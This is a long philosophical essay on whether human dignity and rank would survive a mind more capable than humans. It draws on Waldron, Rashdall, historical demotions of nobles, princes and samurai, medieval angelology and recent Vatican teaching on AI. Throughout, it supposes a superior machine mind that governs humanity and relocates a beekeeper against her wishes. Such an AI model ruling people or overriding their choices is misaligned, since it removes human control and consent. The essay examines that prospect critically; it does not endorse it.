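In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron separates two claims that human equality may involve. Continuous equality means that there are no moral divisions among humans like the one people commonly draw between humans and animals. Distinctive equality means that humans are one another's equals on a basis that sets them apart from animals.

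Continuous equality concerns only humans, so a superior mind could arrive without disturbing it. The mind would violate it only by sorting people into ranks, for instance by giving a larger say to those who reason most as it does. Distinctive equality compares humans with animals, and humans would still differ from animals in whatever way they differ now. But the basis of that equality might no longer be special to humans, and the effect of this would depend largely on how the basis works.

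Waldron's account uses John Rawls's idea of a range property. Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, explains this idea with the map of California. Someone in San Francisco and someone who has just crossed the border from Oregon are equally in California, although one is much further in. Similarly, people differ in how well they reason, but all who pass a certain threshold are equally within the range. Waldron thinks several properties matter together, including personal autonomy, reason, the capacity for moral thought and action, and the capacity for love.

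On this view, a superior mind that reasons, chooses and acts morally has crossed the same border as everyone else, so it would be people's equal in dignity however far its abilities exceeded theirs. A mind that could do all this but could not love would be harder to place. It might be outside the human range without being above or below it, a possibility that a ladder like Hooker's leaves out.

Hastings Rashdall, who claimed more than equal consideration for "higher" races, would have rejected this conclusion. Waldron began his Gifford Lectures with Rashdall for two reasons, according to the University of Edinburgh's notice of the first lecture (2024). Rashdall's theory makes clear what a believer in basic equality has to reject, and it suggests "insidious ways" in which people might revive the denial of that equality. Ranking minds could be one of those ways.

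Rashdall argued that anyone who places humans above animals already accepts that capacity matters. He thought the same principle applied to differences between human groups, even if those were small by comparison. He held that a higher life was worth more than a lower one even if few people could attain it and the rest gained nothing from it, and he did not claim that the groups he ranked lower would eventually benefit.

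Part of Waldron's answer is the factual claim that human beings share capacities for understanding and feeling that vary little between people or societies. Someone listening to a stranger from anywhere in the world can recognise love, ambition, bereavement and humiliation in terms that would make sense to the stranger. Rashdall thought he saw a gap in capacity between white people and others, but there was none. With a superior mind, we are supposing that the gap is real, so this part of the answer fails, though not completely. The mind could talk with people and understand their griefs in their own terms, as people cannot do with dogs, but people might understand very little of what mattered to the mind.

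The rest of the answer is the range property, in which critics had already found weaknesses before anyone applied it to machines. Sagar collects their objections. Ian Carter asks why people should attend to the range and ignore differences of degree within it, if the underlying capacity is what makes the range important. Richard Arneson asks what could justify giving full equality to a being just above a threshold and denying it to one just below. Arneson and Cupit also doubt that anyone could set the threshold without assuming equality in advance. Sagar thinks that Waldron answers none of these objections and really believes in equality because of his Christian faith. VoegelinView's *One Another's Equals* also criticizes Waldron's description of the range properties as probably a cluster of related capacities, saying it reads like an evasion.

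A superior mind makes Carter's question much more pressing. It also raises the question, which the critics did not need to ask, of whether there might be a second threshold above the one between animals and humans. Anyone who draws that first line has admitted that such lines exist. The mind could accept the whole theory of range properties, agree that all humans are equal within their range, and claim to belong to a higher one.

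When a flood threatens her hives, the beekeeper whose village the superior mind wants to clear moves them without consulting the bees, and she thinks no worse of herself for it. If she defends this by saying that she is far more intelligent than a bee, the mind can use the same defence when it moves her. She would do better to say that bees cannot object and she can. A being either can object or cannot, and a brilliant objector has no greater right to a hearing than a slow one. Courts already work on this principle when they let lawyers speak for people who argue badly. This reply gives the threshold a purpose and offers an answer to Carter, since people do not get a hearing in proportion to their eloquence. The mind must also name some further ability that would make her objections count for less, and greater intelligence is not obviously one.

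The reply has a problem, because newborn babies and some people with profound disabilities cannot object either. Waldron includes them in *One Another's Equals* by appealing to the potential of their species, which even the cleverest animal does not share. But if a species' potential determines which range its members belong to, the superior mind can point out that no human, however gifted, belongs to a species that could reach its level. The same argument could then exclude all humans from a higher rank, if there is one.

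So Waldron's case against Rashdall only partly carries over. It gives good reason to think that a being who can understand and contest a decision has crossed the threshold that matters, but it does not prove that there are no others. Nor does equal rank guarantee equal consideration. A mind might hear the beekeeper out and still judge its own higher life worth more than hers, much as people who love their dogs still spend more on their own dental care.

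### Which versions are at risk

A theory that bases human dignity on having the highest rank would fail as soon as a superior mind arrived. Neither Hooker nor Pufendorf held such a theory, and Hooker could not have, because he placed God and the angels above humans.

A superior mind also threatens theories that tie rank to an amount of ability, which are more common. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century moral philosopher whom Bacin quotes, wrote that knowledge "raises one being upon another" and called it the foundation of "our whole dignity". Even Robert Burns's poem "For a' That", which Waldron admires for its mockery of titles, calls "the pith o' sense, an' pride o' worth" a higher rank. A superior mind would have more knowledge and more sense than people do. If people rank above dogs because they have more of such abilities, that mind ranks above people for the same reason. Its surplus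 makes no difference to people's rank if they only need to have enough.

Rank is safest from a superior mind when it is understood as a set of entitlements, and Etinson's lower limit is the clearest example. A superior mind would not reduce these entitlements merely by existing or being cleverer than everyone else. Waldron's richer version also includes a share in government. People would lose that share if the superior mind ruled them, but the cause would be its rule and not its higher rank. The beekeeper would lose the same part of her rank if a stupid despot took away her vote.

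## What happened to rank when hierarchies changed

People of high rank have sometimes come under a new superior or seen the end of the order that gave them their rank. France abolished its nobility in 1790, some German princes became other princes' subjects in 1806, and Japan's government took away the samurai's stipends and swords in 1876. In each case lawmakers had to decide which parts of the old rank to keep, so we can see whether someone could lose one part of a rank and keep the rest. All three cases belong to a longer change in which honour, held by only some people, gave way to a dignity that everyone has.

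### From honour to dignity

The sociologist Peter Berger described this change in a 1970 essay, *On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor*. In a passage that *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes, he calls honour "a direct expression of status", which unites social equals and separates them from their inferiors. Dignity belongs instead to a humanity "divested of all socially imposed roles or norms". In a world of honour, an officer finds out who he is by being a good officer and loses himself if he deserts, while in a world of dignity he finds out who he is by setting that role aside. Berger observed that Americans no longer understood an insult as an injury in its own right, and that their law gave no remedy unless the insult did some further harm.

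If honour and dignity separate this cleanly, a superior mind might take away people's honour and leave their dignity. An engineer who had planned flood defences for thirty years would lose the work that gave her standing in her town, but she would keep her dignity as a human being. But Berger later called it a paradox that individual autonomy is "a liberation from social constraints" and also "a social construction" (Berger, 1985). People learned to think of themselves as more than their roles in societies where they could change roles, and they might not go on thinking so in a society with no important roles to offer them.

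The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that honour is unequal by definition. His example is the Order of Canada, a public award that would be worthless if the government gave it to every adult Canadian. Everyone shares in dignity, by contrast, and Taylor thinks that only dignity is compatible with a democratic society. He mentions the American practice of calling everybody Mr, Mrs or Miss, where older societies had called some people Lord or Lady and others by a bare surname. Rosen's example of first names is the reverse, with titles dropped rather than extended to everyone.

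Taylor argues that people with equal dignity still depend on what others think of them. In a hierarchical society, a person's position settled who they were, and recognition came with it. Modern people have to work out an identity in dialogue with others and win recognition for it, which they may fail to do. Taylor reports that some feminists argue women in patriarchal societies have adopted a low opinion of themselves, and so may be unable to use new opportunities even when the outward obstacles disappear. A superior mind could give people a low opinion of their abilities just by describing those abilities honestly. How much this hurt would depend on whose opinion they cared about. Taylor stresses the role of "significant others", such as parents and the people one loves, most of whom would presumably still be human.

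Another philosopher, Kwame Anthony Appiah, doubts that honour has gone. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he treats it as an entitlement to respect. Some of this respect is esteem, which people compete for, but people also owe each other respect as peers. Human dignity can then be a form of honour in which all human beings are peers. *Notes on Honor*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes vertical honour, which people earn by deeds, from horizontal honour, which comes with membership of a group and which members have to uphold. Human dignity differs from horizontal honour because a person can't forfeit it by behaving badly.

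Appiah also argues that honour achieved what moral argument alone had not. English gentlemen had long known that duelling was illegal and unchristian, but they gave it up only when it began to look ridiculous. British workers campaigned against slavery partly because it dishonoured labour, and so dishonoured them. Philosophers had paid little attention to honour. According to an essay published by Reset DOC, "honor" appears only three times in the index to the thirty-three volumes of John Stuart Mill's collected works.

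If Appiah is right, honour might outlast the arrival of a superior mind, because people could still respect one another as peers. Even competitive esteem can survive if people compete only with one another. Computers have been able to beat the best chess players since the late 1990s, but players still compete for a human world championship and admire whoever wins it.

### Levelling up in European law

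In James Whitman's history of European law, dignity looks more like honour extended to everyone than a replacement for honour. According to Whitman (2004), Germany and France now promise everyone the treatment that only people of high status received two centuries ago. In the eighteenth century, executioners beheaded high-status offenders and hanged the rest. Among offenders spared execution, men of rank went to comfortable apartments and poor men to penal slavery. Continental prisons now hold all inmates, at least in principle, under a regime once reserved for high-status prisoners such as Voltaire.

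Waldron draws on this history when he argues that equality raises everyone to a high rank. Whitman thinks the United States levelled down instead, so that equality there means everyone has the lowest rank. That might help explain why honour looked obsolete to Berger, who was writing in America.

It can still be a crime in Germany to call someone a jerk. *Enforcing Civility and Respect* (Whitman, 2000) traces the details of this offence to the code of the duel. A duelling manual of 1896 classed a blow among the gravest insults even if it missed, and according to a modern commentary on the criminal code, a slap that misses can still be an insult. For a long time, this law did little for ordinary people. A decision of 1890 explained that the standard for an injury to honour varied with the social circle of the person insulted, so the law gave a labourer's honour little protection.

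Whitman's most contested claim is that this changed largely under the Nazis. In his view, the change required jurists to accept that people of every rank had honour, and ordinary people to be able to defend theirs in court. Nazi jurists redefined honour as committed participation in the national community and held that Germans of any class could fight a duel. When reformers proposed sending insult cases to arbitration, most Nazi commentators objected that honour was too important for that. In a 2003 chapter, Whitman adds the example of the regime's courts of social honour, which women workers and apprentices often used. Moran (2004), in *In the Glass Darkly*, quotes his judgement that this heralded "a real attack on traditional hierarchical norms in the workplace".

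The Nazis extended honour only to people they counted as German by race, and Whitman thinks this exclusion was linked to raising lower-ranked Germans. Following the sociologists Georg Simmel and Erving Goffman, he holds that people have a strong instinct to believe they deserve respect because they are better than others. Raising some people therefore "almost inevitably" meant insisting that others were inferior. On this view, a porter could feel equal to a count because the regime invited them both to despise Jews.

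The legal scholar Gerald Neuman (2003), in *On Fascist Honour and Human Dignity*, replied that human dignity is a different idea because every human being has it. As Moran reports, he looks for its source in the United Nations Charter and the Universal Declaration, and puts Nazi honour's positive contribution to them at "nil". He thinks the idea passed from the international community to Germany. He also finds the evidence about workers mixed, since many supposed Nazi innovations had roots in the trade unions of the Weimar Republic or in international labour goals. Gordon (2004), in *Codes of Honour*, thinks Neuman underestimates the subtlety of Whitman's case. Whitman accepts that postwar law is hostile to racial hierarchy, and claims only that its concern with civility and reputation is an old aristocratic one that reached the present through fascist law.

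Neuman's account better explains who has dignity, while Whitman's better explains why Germans expect it to protect them from rudeness. But Whitman's own evidence weakens his case for the role he gives the Nazis. He notes that a minority of German jurists had argued since the 1840s that all Germans had a claim to honour, and he quotes a 1925 commentary that already allowed for an honour common to all human beings. The Nazis seem to have spread an existing idea and restricted it by race.

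Moran reports that Whitman's hardest question is whether it is possible to "maintain everybody at the top of the social scale". If Whitman is right about the instinct behind honour, a superior mind might cause trouble even if it demeaned no one, because people who felt they had lost status might try to place themselves above other people.

### Princes who became subjects

In the Holy Roman Empire, a ruling prince had only the emperor above him, and lawyers called such a prince immediate. To mediatize him was to put another ruler between him and the emperor. In July 1806 sixteen German rulers joined Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine and mediatized dozens of their neighbours. Merit had little to do with who became sovereign. The prince of Fürstenberg, who had governed a sizeable territory in the south-west, became a subject, while the count of Leyen, who had a tiny one, became a sovereign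 prince, helped by his uncle, the Empire's archchancellor.

The treaty gave the new sovereigns legislation, supreme jurisdiction, conscription, taxation and general control of public order. The mediatized princes kept their estates as private property, together with their lower courts, mines, forests and hunting rights. A prince accused of a crime could still demand trial by his peers, and no court could confiscate his lands.

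After Napoleon's defeat, Article 14 of the German Federal Act of 8 June 1815 kept the mediatized houses in the high nobility and preserved their equality of birth with the reigning houses. Their heads became the foremost nobles of the states where they now lived, with tax privileges and exemption from conscription. In 1825 the assembly of the German Confederation agreed to give the heads of the princely houses the style *Durchlaucht*, or Serene Highness.

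Equality of birth mattered most in marriage, because a prince who married beneath him usually could not pass his rank to his children. Archduke Friedrich of Austria did not have this problem when he married Isabella of Croÿ in 1878, because the Croÿs were a mediatized house, one that had lost its territory in 1806 but kept its equality of birth with ruling families. Isabella's lady-in-waiting, Countess Sophie Chotek, came from an old Bohemian family without that status. Before Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, could marry Sophie in 1900, he had to renounce the succession for any children they might have.

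The princes lost most of their authority in 1806 and most of their courts after the revolutions of 1848. They kept much of their esteem and many of their entitlements until the Weimar constitution of 1919 abolished privileges of birth and turned titles into parts of surnames. It is harder to judge how their view of themselves changed. They could still think of themselves as princes, since they married as princes and people addressed them that way, but they now owed allegiance to men who had been their equals.

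### A nobility without privileges

The French National Assembly began to abolish noble privileges on the night of 4 August 1789. Within a week it had ended the nobility's tax exemptions and manorial courts and opened public office to all citizens. The distinctions that remained were mostly honorary. The decree of 19 June 1790 abolished hereditary nobility for ever, along with titles, coats of arms and liveries, and required citizens to use only their real family names. Several nobles supported it, including Lafayette. The comte de Mirabeau reportedly complained that the newspapers had confused Europe for three days by calling him by his family name, Riquetti.

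Nobles kept their property at first and had the same civil rights as other citizens. Everyone now had some of the protections that had once belonged to nobles. According to Whitman, the constitution of 1791 protected citizens against "calumnies and insults relative to private life", which its drafters regarded as part of personal honour. The penal code of the same year prescribed beheading, previously a gentleman's death, for everyone condemned to die. The first person guillotined, in April 1792, was a highwayman.

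This equality did not last. A law of September 1793 made suspects of former nobles who had not constantly shown their attachment to the Revolution. Another, in April 1794, barred former nobles from Paris, ports and fortified towns. A third, in November 1797, put them on the same footing as foreigners who wanted to become citizens, though officials hardly enforced it. The Assembly had abolished nobility as a rank, but later governments gave former nobles what Waldron calls a sortal-status, which carried legal disadvantages instead of privileges.

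Honour also survived the Revolution. Whitman cites the historian Norman Hampson, who argued that the Revolution transferred some features of aristocratic honour from the individual to the nation. Under Napoleon, soldiers were again the most respected members of society, but the emperor decided what they owed and what they would receive. Napoleon created new titles in 1808, and the constitutional charter of 1814 gave the old nobility its titles back. The charter also let the king create more nobles, but he could give them only ranks and honours, without exemption from any of the burdens of society. The old nobles thus recovered their titles without their former entitlements, some of which commoners had gained. After twenty-four years without legal titles, they evidently still wanted them and still considered themselves different from everyone else.

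### Stipends and swords

Japan's samurai lost more than the mediatized princes, and faster, to a government made up largely of other samurai. Before the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which returned power to the emperor, they were hereditary retainers of regional lords, who paid them stipends in rice. Only samurai could wear two swords, and they could legally kill a commoner who gravely insulted them. The new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and with them the offices many samurai had held. Its conscription law of January 1873 made military service a duty for men of every class. The proclamation announcing conscription described the samurai as having lived in idleness for generations.

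In March 1876 the government banned the wearing of swords in public, except by soldiers, police and officials in ceremonial dress. In August it replaced all the remaining stipends with bonds, which paid so little interest that many lower samurai became much poorer. Former samurai kept the official designation *shizoku* (families of warrior descent) until 1947, but it soon carried almost no privileges. They were also educated, and they filled many of the posts in the new bureaucracy, police and schools.

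Some former samurai rebelled. In October 1876 nearly 200 members of the League of the Divine Wind attacked the garrison in Kumamoto with swords and spears. They refused to use guns, which they regarded as foreign. The next year Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new government, led at least 30,000 men from Satsuma against it. A largely conscript army defeated them.

The Kumamoto rising is good evidence that the sword ban had damaged how some samurai understood themselves, because the rebels gave up any real chance of winning in order to fight with swords. Saigō's rebellion is weaker evidence, because he had already left the government in 1873 after a quarrel about Korea, and Satsuma was resisting control from Tokyo. Most samurai never rebelled. The mediatized princes did not rebel either, but this may not mean that people accept losing authority if they keep their income and honours,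 because the princes had few soldiers and Napoleon had many.

### Superiors who were human

None of these cases involved a mind more capable than any human, so they bear on one only by analogy. The princes offer the most hopeful comparison because their rank, like the Countess of Rutland's, was high and well protected but carried no sovereign power. They were also used to having a superior, since immediacy had been an honour that consisted partly in being directly under the emperor. People facing a superior mind would be spared one thing the princes endured in 1806, which was having to submit to former equals.

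But the princes' new sovereigns had reasons to be generous. Their own right to rule rested on birth, so dismissing the birth of a Fürstenberg would have weakened their own claim. The Federal Act was also an agreement among many states, so no king could change Article 14 alone. A superior mind would have no relatives among the people it governed, and if there were only one such mind, it would have no treaty partners to enforce its promises.

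The samurai are a closer comparison in that they lost their special function once conscripts with rifles could perform it, as people might lose the work of governing to a mind that did it better. But the Japanese state still needed officials and teachers, so many samurai could find respected new roles. A mind that was better at everything would leave fewer such roles, and people might have to reserve some for themselves, as chess players do with human-only tournaments.

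The French nobles recovered their titles because the governments that had demoted them fell. The superiors in all these cases were people, who grew old, quarrelled and lost wars. Those they had demoted could outlive them, marry into their families or fight them. People under a superior mind could not count on any of this, so even if they received terms as good as those of the mediatized princes, they might never be able to renegotiate.

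## Human dignity beneath God and the angels

The princes, nobles and samurai all had human superiors, but Jews, Christians and Muslims have long believed that people also have superiors in the angels, who are far more intelligent than humans, mostly benevolent, and closely interested in human affairs. Before modern times, almost everyone in Europe who praised the dignity of man believed that angels ranked above him. These writers could not observe a superior mind, but some of them thought hard about what it meant to live under one.

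### A little lower than the angels

In Psalm 8, the psalmist looks up at the moon and stars and asks God, "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" He answers that God has made man a little lower than *elohim*, crowned him with glory and honour, and put sheep, oxen, birds and fish under his feet. The Hebrew word can mean God, gods or heavenly beings, and both the ancient Greek translation and the King James Version have "angels". On any of these readings, man receives his crown from someone above him. He also has animals below him, as he does in Cicero and Pufendorf, but the psalmist is astonished that God notices people at all.

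In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes men and women in his own image and gives them dominion over the animals. Court writers in Egypt and Mesopotamia called their kings images of a god, and many biblical scholars think that Genesis extended this royal title to everyone. If so, it is a very early case of the levelling up that Waldron describes. God later forbids murder because he made man in his image. The ban doesn't depend on dominion, since it still protects a shepherd who loses his flock. The Catholic bioethicist David Albert Jones, in Church Life Journal's *What Angels Can Teach Us About Being Human*, argues that people who forget about angels misread this dominion. He says they see humans as the pinnacle of creation and think the world exists only for human benefit, when humans stand in the middle of it.

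Thomas Aquinas worked out this middle position in his *Summa Theologiae*, written in the 1260s and 1270s. In the part that New Advent's translation titles *The end or term of the production of man*, he asks whether angels are more in the image of God than humans are. He answers that the image consists chiefly in having an intellect, and angels have a more perfect one, so "absolutely speaking" they are more like God. Humans are more like God in some lesser respects. For example, one human comes from another, as God the Son comes from God the Father. But Aquinas adds that such likenesses count only in a creature that has an intellect, because otherwise animals would be in God's image too.

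The angels' superiority does not diminish God's image in humans. For Aquinas, an image must be copied from an original but need not equal it. One egg is not the image of another, however alike they look, because neither is copied from the other. A king's image exists in his son, who shares his nature, and also on a silver coin, which does not. Humans have God's image in the way the coin has the king's. *When Time Is of the Essence* (2001) points out that Aquinas denies that humans are God's image by their essence.

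The coin suggests how a creature's worth might be non-comparative and still depend on something outside the creature. A shilling is still worth a shilling after the mint issues a larger coin, but its value depends on the authority that issued it. In the same way, on this view, the existence of angels doesn't reduce human worth, but that worth depends on God.

Aquinas thought that every human being has the image of God in at least one way, because everyone has a natural aptitude for understanding and loving God. This works much like Waldron's range property, with humans and angels both in the range and angels further inside it. Unlike Waldron, Aquinas thought that differences within the range mattered a good deal. He held that men and women both have the image in its main sense, but that only men have it in a secondary sense, because God made woman from man and for him.

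### A guardian for every soul

Aquinas also believed that each person has a guardian angel from birth until death. In New Advent's *The guardianship of the good angels*, he first considers an objection that resembles the complaint about pets: children and the sick need guardians because they cannot look after themselves, but adults have free will and know right from wrong. He replies that adults can guard themselves only up to a point, because their passions weaken their attachment to what is good and they often make mistakes when applying general principles to particular cases. Someone could use nearly the same argument to defend letting a superior mind govern humanity.

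Yet Aquinas treats the guardian angel as a sign of human dignity. He quotes Saint Jerome, who wrote, "Great is the dignity of souls", because each has an angel to guard it. Aquinas argues that God's providence is chiefly concerned with what lasts for ever. Among perishable creatures only the species lasts, so one angel can probably look after a whole species, but every human soul is immortal and has its own angel. Like the angel, a president's bodyguard is stronger than the person guarded, notices dangers sooner and may push her to the floor without asking, but people don't generally think this demeans her, because people guard what they value.

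Medieval theologians worried more about whether serving people insulted the angels. In *The Mission Of The Angels*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas considers the objection that angels would not serve people because only inferiors serve. He answers that angels serve God first and people second. Similarly, a duke sent by his king to escort a kitchen maid through a dangerous forest is still serving the king. Another objection is that angels would lose some of their dignity by leaving heaven. Aquinas replies that a king loses none when he gets up from his throne.

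The New Testament supports him. The Letter to the Hebrews describes angels as "ministering spirits" whom God sends to serve those who will inherit salvation, and adds that God has not made angels rulers of the world to come. Paul tells the Christians of Corinth that they will one day judge angels. When the narrator of Revelation falls at an angel's feet, a posture that Kant later thought beneath human dignity even in worship, the angel tells him to stop and calls himself a fellow servant. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, Augustine taught that angels and humans form one city under one king. Angels therefore had greater abilities than people, but they were senior servants of the same God and did not own people.

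Aquinas also limits what guardians do. They enlighten people invisibly, and people can ignore them. If someone comes to ruin, Aquinas blames the person and not the angel. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he holds that only God can move a human will from within, so an angel can at most persuade. The guardianship is also temporary. Aquinas compares life to an unsafe road, on which travellers need a guard only until they arrive. In heaven, a person has an angel "to reign with him" instead. People under a superior mind could expect no such end unless the mind planned to hand power back.

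Aquinas asks whether angels grieve for the people they guard and decides that they do not, because they want whatever divine justice permits. He compares them to a sailor who willingly throws his cargo overboard in a storm, though he would not choose to in calm weather. If a superior mind felt the same way about the beekeeper whose village it had to clear, she might reasonably object to being sacrificed. A medieval believer could accept the comparison because he trusted God to govern the world.

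The Dominican friar Robert Ombres (2005) suggests in *God, Angels and Us* that humans are under the care of angels as wild lions in Africa are under the care of people. People protect the lions' land, food and water and could easily exterminate them, but the lions know nothing of this and go on living as lions. The lion is better off than Sparrow's dog in that it never has to please anyone, so it loses nothing in bearing. But it keeps its bearing because it doesn't know that it depends on people, whereas the beekeeper would know who had decided to clear her village.

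### Whether humans and angels have the same powers

Aquinas measured natural dignity by rational powers, and he attributed more of these powers to angels than Augustine did. According to the historian of philosophy Bonnie Kent, he argued that angels have more natural dignity than humans because they can know more and have greater freedom of choice. Kent reports that medieval thinkers gave far more attention to whether all rational creatures had equal dignity than to whether all human beings did.

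The Franciscan Peter Olivi, who was a generation younger than Aquinas, reversed Aquinas's reasoning from powers to dignity. Christ had promised that his followers would be equal to the angels in heaven, and Olivi inferred that humans and angels must already have the same kind of rational powers. Another Franciscan, John Duns Scotus, appealed to the same passages of scripture and argued that human rational powers are by nature no more limited than those of angels. He thought that people depend on their senses for knowledge because of their present state, not because of a limit in the intellect itself.

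On Scotus's view, people are below angels roughly as a prisoner is below a free man of equal talent. Their lower rank is what Waldron calls a condition-status, and they will leave it behind. For Aquinas, it is a sortal-status, because humans and angels are permanently different sorts of being, although grace can bring both to God.

The same question would arise about a superior mind. If the beekeeper could follow its reasons for the flood channel after enough years of study, the mind has the same kind of powers as she does but uses them much better. It would owe her an explanation, as an expert owes one to a layman. If no amount of study would help, she is in the position Aquinas assigned to humans. Olivi's argument cannot settle the question for anyone who doubts the promise it starts from. Scotus's claim about the intellect could be true without the promise, but he could not test it against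 a mind whose reasoning people could examine.

Pini (2021), in *Duns Scotus on the dignities of human nature*, explains that Scotus believed humans have several dignities, not all based on natural powers. One is the natural dignity of rational animals, for whose sake the material world exists. The others are supernatural, and come from God's becoming human and from his choosing particular people for glory. Because God became a man and never an angel, humans have an honour that the angels lack, although they have done nothing to earn it.

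### Rank that does not follow ability

Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote his *Oration* in 1486 to introduce a public debate in Rome, which the pope prevented. Editors later titled it *On the Dignity of Man*. Pico begins by rejecting the usual reasons for admiring human beings, such as the sharpness of their senses and reason, because these reasons don't justify admiring man more than the angels. He then imagines God telling Adam that every other creature has a fixed nature, but that Adam has no place of his own and may choose what to become. Adam can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the divine.

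Pico's humans therefore have no fixed rank, and their ability to move between ranks makes them remarkable. He urges his readers to rival the highest angels in dignity and glory, and promises that if they want this, they will be in no way inferior. The dignity in this passage belongs to the angels, and people may come to share it. The arrival of a superior mind would not lower such a being, since it would add another rank to aim for. It would do harm if it kept people at one rank, for instance by keeping them so comfortable that they stopped trying to become anything else. But Pico thought that people rose through philosophy and with God's help, and it is not obvious that study could raise anyone to the level of a mind far above the human range.

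In the Qur'an, God honours a newcomer, Adam, above the angels. God tells the angels that he will place a deputy on earth. They ask why he would choose a creature that will shed blood, when they already praise him. God teaches Adam the names of all things, and Adam recites them to the angels, who did not know them. God then orders the angels to bow down to Adam. They all obey except Iblis, one of the jinn, another order of spirits. Iblis says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. In the *Life of Adam and Eve*, an early Jewish or Christian work, the devil also refuses to worship Adam, saying that Adam is inferior and younger.

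Like Rashdall, Iblis argues that a better nature gives a higher claim, and Muslims have generally taken his refusal as the model of sinful pride. Adam's knowledge of the names could suggest that his rank does follow ability, but he knows them only because God taught him, and God never tells Iblis that clay is better than fire. Elsewhere in the Qur'an, God prefers the children of Adam to "many" of his creatures, and theologians have disagreed about whether the angels are among them. The Mu'tazilites, a school known for its trust in reason, ranked angels above even the prophets, while most of their Ash'arite opponents ranked the prophets higher.

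The story supports people's claim to a rank that does not depend on having the greatest powers. It is also a warning, because a superior machine mind would be the newcomer this time. A person who denies it any standing because it is made of silicon, not flesh, reasons much like Iblis. But the angels bowed because God told them to, and nobody with that authority has told people to bow to a machine.

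### The ranks of angels and the ranks of men

Medieval Christians believed that God made everyone in his image, but this did not lead them to treat everyone as equal. Kent finds little Christian support, from the Church Fathers to the end of the Middle Ages, for the idea that all humans have equal dignity simply as humans. According to Brady's *The Evolution of Human Dignity in Catholic Morality* (2021), Aquinas used *dignitas* and related words more than a thousand times, but the phrase "human dignity" only once. He thought that a just ruler distributes goods in proportion to people's dignity, and that people can lose dignity by sinning or by being dismissed from the senate. He accepted slavery, though he held that a master had to let a slave eat, sleep and marry.

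Aquinas also defined dignity as something's goodness on account of itself, which sounds like inner worth rather than rank. Rosen adds that, for Aquinas, a thing has this goodness by occupying its proper place in God's creation. Some places are higher than others, so this goodness is unequal even though it is intrinsic. An oboe and a first violin are each good in themselves when they play their own parts, even if the composer gave the violin the better one.

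Leo XIII used this view politically. In an encyclical of 1878 that Rosen quotes, he wrote that God had made some choirs of angels subject to others, and concluded that God had also appointed orders in society "differing in dignity, rights, and power". Two years later he told wives to obey their husbands. He defended workers in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), and Brady notes that he gave the poor a status the rich had to respect, but he still spoke more readily of distinctions between people than of equality.

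Accepting superior minds has thus harmed people on earth. Once people think it is right and beautiful for some beings to stand above others, those who already hold power can present their own position as part of the same order. If a benevolent superior mind governed humanity, the people who maintained it or spoke for it might do this too. The beekeeper could then rank below the mind, the ministry that relays its decisions and a neighbour with a relative at the ministry. Even if the mind never demeaned her, officials at the ministry or the neighbour could.

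The Catholic Church changed its teaching slowly under Leo XIII and much faster under Pius XII, who was pope from 1939 to 1958. Brady describes the result as an equal and unconditional dignity for everyone, regardless of social class. Rosen calls the Church's support for the Universal Declaration and the German constitution its final peace treaty with the French Revolution. His more recent example of dignity without equality is the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam (1990), in which the Organisation of the Islamic Conference declared that women have equal dignity with men but did not say that they have equal rights.

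### Vatican teaching on dignity and machines

In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's doctrinal office declared that every human person has an infinite dignity, which no circumstance can remove. It distinguished four dimensions of dignity, which New Oxford Review's *On Dignity* describes. Ontological dignity comes from being made in God's image. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, social dignity on their living conditions, and existential dignity on whether life feels worthy of a human being. People can lose all of these except ontological dignity. Much of what Aquinas called dignity falls under the three they can lose. He wrote in the *Summa* that some created things have "a certain infinite dignity" because of their special closeness to God, but he said this of Christ's humanity, the happiness of heaven and the Virgin Mary, not of every human being.

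The declaration explains the first dimension using the sixth-century philosopher Boethius's definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature", which he applied to God and angels as well as humans. A writer for Catholic Moral Theology accordingly argues that people have moral status because of their rational and relational nature, which they share with angels, and not because of their species. On this view, human dignity does not require humans to be the only rational beings, or the most rational, and a machine with a rational nature would also be a person.

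*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, denies that machines have such a nature. It acknowledges that some people expect AI to surpass human intellectual capacities. It replies that AI performs tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, relationships and an openness to truth. It also replies that a person's worth depends on having been created in God's image, not on skills or achievements. The second reply is safer, because the first could turn out to be false of some future system, while the second would hold even if a machine had everything that Aquinas attributed to angels.

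Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), presents humanity with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. It is dated 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, by Leo XIII, from whom he took his name. Leo XIII defended ranks in society, but Leo XIV's encyclical has a section on the equal dignity of all human beings. It also contrasts transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, with an authentic "more than human" that comes through grace. Like Pico, Leo XIV wants people to rise, but he thinks it matters how they do it. The USCCB's report on the launch, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), quotes the Christian conviction that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

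In August 2026 the pope told a group of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He also warned of "economic colonialism", which suggests he was thinking of people who use machines to dominate others. Sparrow's case is different because the machine itself is the master, although a Catholic could object to both kinds of domination.

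### A superior with nobody above it

Christians who believed in angels accepted that a superior mind looked after them and still thought humans had dignity. This is good evidence that the two beliefs are compatible. It is weaker evidence about how people would feel if such a mind arrived, because the angels had always been there. They were also invisible, and they left people to govern cities and build bridges.

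For someone who believes in God, a superior mind might change little. It would be another creature, less intelligent than the angels, and human worth would still come from God. The matter is harder if the superior is a machine with no God above it. Angelic guardianship was no insult, partly because angels and people were both subject to God, and a man who felt that his angel had neglected him could pray to God directly. The beekeeper has nobody above the mind to appeal to. A law that bound both the beekeeper and the mind could take God's place only if someone could enforce it against the mind.

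A shared end is easier to carry over from angels to a superior mind, because the mind and the beekeeper may both want her to survive the flood. But God set the final end that angels and humans shared, and no third party has settled in advance what would be good for the beekeeper. She may care more about dying in her own house than about living to ninety in a safer one, and the mind may disagree.

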